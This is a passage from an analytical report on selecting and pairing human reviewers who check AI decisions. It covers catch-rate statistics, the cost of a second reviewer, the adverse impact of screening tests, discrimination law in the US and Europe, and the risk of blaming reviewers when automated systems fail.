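The 15-point spread is an assumption, and there are few published figures to replace it. Chen and colleagues report that overreliance had a standard deviation of 16.5 points among tutors and 11.4 among crowdworkers. Much of this variation is due to chance, because each person judged only 20 responses that the AI had got wrong, including four on a screen without the AI's verdict. Removing the chance variation with the binomial formula leaves a true spread of about 13 points among tutors and 6 among crowdworkers. Because each group had fewer than 50 people, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere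 from 7 to 17 points among tutors and from 0 to 10 among crowdworkers.

The figures for airport screeners also implied a spread of about 6 points, though the screeners had no AI advice to resist. Radiologists seem to differ more. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), the chest X-ray study with 140 participants, measured the share of genuine findings each radiologist spotted without the AI. The shares ranged from 20% to 93%, but the middle half of the radiologists were within about 15 points of each other, which would mean a standard deviation of about 11 points if the shares were normally distributed. This spread again includes some luck, and it reflects skill at reading X-rays rather than resistance to wrong advice.

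Small studies of radiologists with different levels of experience suggest larger differences. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists saw AI-suggested grades. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. All three groups rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right.

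In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI flagged aneurysms that weren't there. Without the AI, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers each rated 60% to 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With it, they rated 23%, 47% and 63% as unremarkable, respectively. The AI therefore seems to have created a gap between the groups that skill at reading the scans did not explain. But the study had only nine readers, so one unusual reader could have changed a whole group's result.

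If gaps this large are typical, choosing experienced radiologists could help more than any test of working memory. That would be surprising given the figure of .07 for years of experience in general, although the studies behind it did not measure resistance to wrong advice. The gaps also compare beginners with veterans, so a hospital that interviews only veterans would already have this benefit.

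Average catch rates may also be below 50%. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists got 28% of their decisions right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Adding 7.5 points would still leave them wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

For reviewers of similar background, a spread of 15 points therefore looks like the high end of a plausible range. A smaller spread reduces every gain, and it reduces the gain from the planted-error test further because the test becomes less reliable when people differ less. These are the gains from choosing the top 30%, with the average kept at 50%.

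| True spread in catch rates | Trait, r = .20 | Working memory, r = .43 | Test with 20 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 3.5 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 10 points | 2.3 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 6 points | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

If the spread among reviewers is 6 points, the test is barely better than the working-memory score would be, and it would need about 133 planted errors to be as reliable as it was with a spread of 15 points. An employer should therefore estimate the spread among its own reviewers before paying for a long test.

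### Adding a second reviewer

Instead of looking for a better reviewer, the employer could have two average ones check each case and override the AI if either objects. The pair misses an error only if both miss it, so

catch rate of the pair = 1 − [(1 − c)² + ρ c(1 − c)],

where c is each reviewer's catch rate and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer catching an error and the other catching it too. Two independent reviewers who each catch 50% together catch 75%. If their results correlate at .5, they catch 62.5%.

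Two reviewers' misses are probably somewhat correlated, since a subtle error or a persuasive explanation can fool both of them. If that correlation is ρ, a second reviewer adds 25 × (1 − ρ) points, which is more than the 14 points gained by selecting reviewers with the planted-error test only if ρ is below about .44. The employer can measure ρ by giving its reviewers the same planted errors.

However, the pair also combines its members' false overrides. Suppose each person falsely overrides 5% of correct outputs, these mistakes correlate in the same way as catches, and selected reviewers make no more of them than average. The results for 1,000 decisions with 50 errors are as follows.

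| Arrangement | Errors caught | False overrides |
|---|---|---|
| One average reviewer | 25 | 48 |
| One reviewer from the top 30% on the r = .20 trait | 27 | 48 |
| One reviewer from the top 30% on working memory | 29 | 48 |
| One reviewer from the top 30% on the planted-error test | 32 | 48 |
| Two average reviewers, correlation .5 | 31 | 70 |
| Two average reviewers, independent | 38 | 93 |

The second reviewer adds about 3.6 false overrides for every extra error caught, so even before counting wages, adding one is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a false override. Wages nearly double, because the second reviewer can skip only the cases that the first has already overridden, which saves just 7% of their work.

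Adding a second reviewer lowers accuracy when reviewers override the AI too readily. If the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment were paired and judged independently, their catch rate would rise from 34% to 56%, but their false override rate would also rise from 21% to 37%, and their accuracy would fall from 70% to about 62%.

An employer can also select reviewers with the planted-error test and assign two of them to each decision. Each reviewer selected this way would catch 64% of the AI's errors. Together, the two would catch 87% if their results are independent and about 75% if their results correlate at .5.

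### When selection pays

Selection takes far fewer hours than adding a second reviewer when the same person reviews many cases. At two minutes per case, a full-time reviewer handles about 48,000 cases a year. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, that is 2,400 errors, and a 14-point gain in the detection rate means catching nearly 340 more of them. Testing a candidate on 20 planted errors at the same error rate takes about 13 hours, so an employer that hires 30% of candidates needs about 44 hours of testing per post. A second reviewer would need about 1,600 hours a year.

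On the same assumptions, selecting for even the weak trait would take a few minutes of testing and add more than 80 catches a year. This may be worthwhile if the trait predicts catch rates and the test doesn't reject one group of applicants much more often than others.

False overrides can easily cancel these benefits. The same reviewer sees 45,600 correct outputs a year, so a false override rate one percentage point higher adds 456 mistakes a year, more than the extra AI errors caught by using the test to select reviewers.

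Selection is most worthwhile when there are many candidates for few posts, missed errors have serious consequences, and the employer can test people on errors like those they will face. It is least worthwhile when the employer hires nearly every qualified applicant, reviewers perform alike, or the AI changes so often that test results soon go out of date. The benefit also depends on how many AI errors a reviewer sees. A specialist who sees only 20 a year would catch about three more if selection raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points, which might justify testing if the errors are missed cancers but not if they are misfiled invoices.

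If one hospital hires the radiologists who are best at catching AI errors, the others have to choose from those who remain, so one employer's gain can be another's loss. The National Academies committee made this point about the whole economy, which has to employ the labour force it has. A national health service that needs every radiologist it can find is in nearly the same position, but it can still gain by choosing which scans each radiologist reads. Brogden showed that the gain from assignment is larger when the predictors for different jobs are less correlated, so it helps most when different radiologists are good at different kinds of scan.

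## Whether screening reviewers is fair and lawful

Selection may harm other people even when it benefits the employer. Candidates who would have reviewed well may lose the job because of a test that barely predicts their performance. The selected reviewers may think alike and miss the same errors. An employer that chose reviewers for their resistance to automation bias may also find it easier to blame them when a badly designed system fails.

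### How a small gap in scores becomes a large gap in hiring

A selection procedure has adverse impact when one protected group passes it at a markedly lower rate than another. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment-discrimination law, and three other agencies adopted a rule of thumb for adverse impact in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths guideline, agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

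Suppose that scores in two groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and that 30% of the higher-scoring group pass. The cut-off is then 0.52 standard deviations above that group's average. If the other group averages d standard deviations lower, its pass rate is

pass rate = 1 − Φ(0.52 + d),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a point. With a gap of 0.5, about 15% of the second group pass, so the ratio of the two rates is .51. A gap of only 0.2 gives a pass rate of about 23% and a ratio of .78, which is still under .80, even though the two groups' scores overlap almost completely.

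The ratio also depends on how choosy the employer is.

| Share of the higher-scoring group that passes | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of pass rates, gap of 0.2 | .69 | .78 | .84 | .92 |
| Ratio of pass rates, gap of 0.5 | .37 | .51 | .62 | .79 |

Selection improves the catch rate most when employers take only the top few candidates, but that is also when adverse impact is worst.

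With few applicants, the ratio can be misleading. If three of ten men and two of ten women pass, the ratio is .67, but one more woman passing would have made the rates equal. An employer would need about 125 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between pass rates of 30% and 15%. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard differences based on small numbers, and may consider results over a longer period or from similar employers.

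### Measured differences on likely tests

Shane Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) introduced a test of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, much like the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments. Among 3,428 people, mostly students, men solved an average of 1.47 puzzles and women 1.03, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the gap were the same among applicants and 30% of men passed, about 18% of women would pass. The puzzles involve arithmetic, so part of the gap may reflect practice at maths, which a content moderator hardly needs.

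A screen for low neuroticism would probably also favour men. In *Why Can't a Man Be More Like a Woman?*, Schmitt and colleagues (2008) found that women scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on neuroticism than men across 55 countries.

The main concern with testing working memory is age. *Models of Visuospatial and Verbal Memory Across the Adult Life Span* (Park et al., 2002) reports that, among 345 adults, working memory declined steadily from people's twenties, while verbal knowledge increased with age. Testing applicants' memory will therefore tend to favour younger people, but testing their knowledge of the subject may not.

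Combining several weak tests improves the forecast but can also widen the gap. If two unrelated tests each have a gap of 0.4 in the same direction, their total has a gap of about 0.57, and the ratio at a 30% pass rate falls from .59 to .46.

These studies didn't involve people applying to review AI decisions, and earlier selection into a profession may have narrowed the gaps. An employer would have to measure the gaps among its own applicants.

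### Rejecting people on a weak forecast

A gap in test scores is larger than the gap in performance that it forecasts. If the test has a validity of r, and nothing else about the groups affects how well they catch errors, then

forecast gap in performance = r × gap in test scores.

Suppose a trait correlates at r = .20 with the share of errors reviewers catch, and two groups' average scores on it differ by 0.5 standard deviations. If catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the lower-scoring group would be expected to catch 1.5 percentage points fewer errors. But selecting the top 30% of scorers would halve that group's chance of getting the job.

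Individual candidates have the same complaint, whatever group they belong to. When an employer hires the top 30% on such a trait, about 46% of the people it rejects have above-average catch rates, compared with 50% if it hired at random. With the test of 20 planted errors (r = .81), the figure is about 32%. That is close to the 29% a perfect test would produce, since an employer that hires only 30% of candidates has to reject some above-average ones.

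### US law on job-related tests

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled on an employer's requirement of a high-school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests for its best-paid departments. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify, according to *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025). The Court held that a requirement with this kind of unequal effect, which lawyers call disparate impact, is unlawful unless the business needs it, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

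Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, a claimant must first show that a particular practice disproportionately affects people of one race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disproportionate impact.

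Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can defend a test with data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. An employer who screens benefits officers for working memory has little such data, because the published correlations come mostly from simulators. A test that asks candidates to find planted errors is easier to defend, because the employer can instead show that its content represents important parts of the job. But the guidelines caution against rejecting people for lacking skills that new staff normally learn in a brief orientation. Evidence that supports a pass mark may also not be enough to justify ranking the candidates who pass.

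An employer can still face a discrimination case over a test it has validated. The EEOC describes a case against Ford, which used a written test of verbal, numerical and spatial reasoning to choose apprentices. Ford had validated the test in 1991, but the test continued to exclude Black applicants disproportionately, and Ford didn't switch when less discriminatory procedures became available. The company settled for $8.55 million and agreed to replace the test. The case is a warning to employers who might screen reviewers for spatial ability because it had the highest correlation with performance in the Air Force meta-analysis.

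### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing these rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs all agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). That September the EEOC told its offices to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone, as The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports. Complainants could still go to court themselves. One of them sued the EEOC for abandoning its duty to investigate, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

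In June 2026 the Justice Department went further with the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. The opinion treats aptitude tests as presumptively job-related, so an employer would only need to show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. Almost any screen for reviewers could meet that standard, because it is plausible that people with better memories check more carefully. Claimants would also have to prove that their alternative is as effective and no more costly or burdensome. It would be hard to show this for a 13-hour planted-error test proposed in place of a ten-minute questionnaire.

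The government is now withdrawing the guidelines themselves. On 31 July 2026, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from the federal hiring rules, although agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's version is the one that matters to private employers. On 16 October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind that version's main provisions. The EEOC plans to publish the rule in November, and it would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

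Title VII still applies, and rejected applicants can still sue. The opinion is the executive branch's legal position and doesn't bind courts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that employers could be worse off in one respect, because they must still prove that a test is job-related but no longer have the official method for proving it. Courts may still find the old principles persuasive.

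Some states are strengthening disparate-impact liability while the federal government retreats from it. New Jersey has put it into rules that cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois will extend it to employment more broadly from June 2027. A company that hires moderators in several states therefore still needs to check its pass rates.

### Age, disability and genetic information

The federal age-discrimination law protects people aged 40 and over. Its test is easier for employers to meet because they can defend a practice that disadvantages older people if it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. EEOC (2012) traces this defence to the Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. City of Jackson*. An employer that uses a working-memory test would have to argue that memory is such a factor, and this would be easier if the employer had shown that memory predicts catch rates.

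The Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees can bring these claims, not job applicants, but a California judge disagreed in a case against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Morse, 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*). Disability claims in the same case can also go ahead (Hill, 2026, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*).

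Disability law sets the most specific requirements for the tests. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (U.S. Code, *Discrimination*), an employer must show that any test that tends to screen out disabled people is job-related and necessary. An attention test, for example, could screen out people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The employer must also make reasonable accommodations. A candidate with impaired hand movement may need another way to mark errors on screen, so that the test doesn't measure how well they use a mouse.

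Employers also can't require a medical examination before making a job offer, and a test for neuroticism might count as one. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality inventory designed partly to detect mental illness was a medical examination, even though the company said it used the results only to measure personality traits. A short questionnaire about ordinary worry may not count, but the risk increases the more it resembles a clinical test.

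The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers from using genetic information in hiring and, with narrow exceptions, from asking for it. The Act counts family medical history as genetic information, so an employer can't ask whether dementia runs in an applicant's family to predict whether the applicant's concentration will last. The Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, so it does little to restrict an ordinary memory test.

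### European law

Directive 2000/78/EC forbids discrimination in employment on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Other directives cover sex and race. A neutral requirement is indirect discrimination if it puts people in one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives set no four-fifths threshold for that disadvantage. The ban on age discrimination also protects younger people, so an employer couldn't simply prefer applicants over 50 on the evidence that young Greek teachers deferred to AI.

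Because the means must be necessary, direct tests are easier to defend than proxies. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a rule that applicants to the Greek police academy had to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court observed that height doesn't necessarily go with physical aptitude, and that the police could test that aptitude directly. By the same reasoning, an employer that could have tested whether candidates catch errors would find it hard to defend using a personality questionnaire instead.

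British law uses a similar legal test, and the UK Supreme Court has made it easier to challenge general ability tests. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority civil servants passed a skills assessment for promotion at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. Older candidates also did badly, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap, although the employer could still try to justify the test.

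If the screening tool is an AI system, the EU's AI Act also applies. The high-risk systems listed in its Annex III include those that evaluate job candidates and those that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. An algorithm that learns which scans to give each reviewer could fall into the second group. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them, and employers must tell workers before using one. A questionnaire with a fixed scoring key written by people is not an AI system under the Act.

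The Act already bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that scanned candidates' faces for signs of stress or boredom during a test would probably be illegal.

### Whether similar reviewers miss the same errors

Successful screening could leave an employer with reviewers who all have the same cognitive profile. If each case goes to one reviewer, a more varied group wouldn't by itself raise the catch rate, but it could help the employer discover what the AI gets wrong. If no reviewer can see a certain kind of error, the employer may never find out that the AI makes it. If three reviewers in ten can see it, they will catch about 30% of those errors and can report the pattern.

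When two people check each case, how much they differ affects how many errors they catch together. On the earlier figures, a pair selected with the planted-error test would catch no more errors than an average pair if selection raised the correlation between their results from 0 to .5. Selecting on a trait with r = .20 raises each reviewer's catch rate by 3.5 points, and a rise in the correlation from 0 to .14 would be enough to cancel that gain.

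Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, found something like this in computer simulations. The best individual problem-solvers tended to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places, so groups of them did worse than randomly chosen groups. The mathematician Abigail Thompson disputed the accompanying theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), and simulated searchers are very different from people reading insurance claims. The Greek teachers are a more relevant example, because humanities teachers deferred more to the AI's marks than maths and science teachers did. A team drawn from one of these backgrounds could share a weakness that a mixed team would not.

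However, a screen that barely predicts reviewers' catch rates can't make those rates much more alike. If a trait correlates with catch rates at r = .20, choosing the top 30% of candidates on that trait removes only about 3% of the variance in catch rates. The trait could still affect which errors people miss, for example if careful people were good with dull cases and bad with crowded displays, but it would have to be more strongly linked to particular errors than to errors in general.

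Differences in reviewers' skill can also do harm. In *Boosting Medical Diagnostics by Pooling Independent Judgments* (2016), Kurvers and colleagues combined the judgements of doctors who had looked for skin and breast cancer. Groups beat their best member when the doctors were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. An employer would therefore want reviewers who are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. Screening for accuracy helps an employer find similarly accurate reviewers, but it may or may not make their mistakes more alike.

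The employer can find out by giving the same planted errors to reviewers who passed the screen and to some who didn't. If those who passed are more likely to miss the same errors, it could pair reviewers from different backgrounds. It would have to choose the pairs by the errors they catch, not by race or sex, since discrimination law also covers assignments. Pairing reviewers who think differently also wouldn't help if they follow a discriminatory AI because it suits their company.

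### Blaming the reviewer

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest person takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, had been looking at a phone. US investigators named this as the main cause, but also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment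 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had created a job in which inattention was predictable.

Selecting reviewers could make this worse. An employer that hires people for their resistance to automation bias can present a missed error as a personal lapse, even if the reviewer had 30 seconds per case and no access to the evidence. But a good test can also protect reviewers. If even the best candidates catch only two thirds of the errors under working conditions, the employer can't reasonably claim that a competent person would have caught them all.

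### The precedent of accident proneness

Employers have used statistics to blame individuals before. During the First World War, British researchers counted accidents among women who made shells in munitions factories. Greenwood and Woods analysed the counts in *The Incidence of Industrial Accidents upon Individuals* (1919). One group of 647 women had 301 accidents in five weeks. The last row shows what we would expect from chance alone if every woman ran the same risk.

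| Accidents per woman | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women observed | 447 | 132 | 42 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Women expected by chance | 406 | 189 | 44 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Many of the 68 women with two or more accidents may have been unlucky rather than careless. Chance alone would have given about 52 women two or more accidents, and those women, 8% of the workforce, would have had 37% of all the accidents.

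The accidents clustered more than expected by chance, and Greenwood and Woods concluded that some women were more prone to accidents. The same pattern could arise if some women used more dangerous machines. Even if all the extra variation came from lasting differences between the women, their accident counts would have a reliability of only about .33, the same as the test with five planted errors.

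In the 1920s psychologists in Britain and Germany attributed such findings to a personal defect, accident proneness, and looked for tests to identify the people who had it. John Burnham's history *Accident Prone* (2009) describes how the idea lost influence as engineers made machines and workplaces safer for everyone, including careless people. But the idea was partly right. Visser and colleagues pooled later studies in *Accident Proneness, Does It Exist?* (2007) and found that more people have repeated accidents than chance predicts.

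An organisation that counts reviewers' known failures could repeat the mistake. Suppose 100 equally good reviewers each miss an average of two errors a year that are later discovered. By chance, about 14 of them will have four or more known misses in a year, and these 14 will account for roughly a third of the total. About 14 others will have none and may look naturally talented. Planted errors are fairer evidence because the organisation can give every reviewer the same number at the same difficulty, but it still needs to plant enough of them to rule out luck.

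### The claims of people the AI judges

The people whose cases reviewers handle also have an interest in who gets the job. They can't choose their reviewer, and a benefit claimant who needs an advance may suffer more from a missed error than a job candidate does from losing one opportunity. A full-time reviewer chosen with the planted-error test might catch nearly 340 more errors a year than an average one, which is a strong reason to accept some unfairness to candidates. There is much less reason to accept it when selecting for a trait that adds at most about 80 catches a year and may add none.

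Giving up tests wouldn't make selection neutral either. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* excluded people as effectively as the aptitude tests did, and credentials such as diplomas also favour those who could afford the training. A manager who picks reviewers after an informal chat may be biased too, and leaves no scores for anyone to examine. Someone rejected for neuroticism has nothing comparable to dispute, whereas an employer can show candidates who fail a job-sample test which errors they missed, and those candidates can argue that an answer was wrong.

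Job samples can still have a large adverse impact. *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection* (Roth et al., 2008) found that Black applicants in the US scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than white applicants on average, a much larger gap than earlier estimates. The gap was smaller on exercises that involved mainly social skills, but checking an AI's output mostly requires knowledge and reasoning. If a planted-error test had the same 0.7 gap and 30% of white applicants passed, only about 11% of Black applicants would pass.

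An employer can reduce the harm without abandoning the test. It can set the pass mark at the level the job requires instead of taking only the highest scorers, although this gives up part of the gain. It can check for planted errors that depend on knowledge the job doesn't require, such as an idiom or a sports rule, and remove them for everyone. It can also let all candidates practise with feedback before the test counts, so it doesn't reject people for lacking a skill they could have learned in an afternoon.
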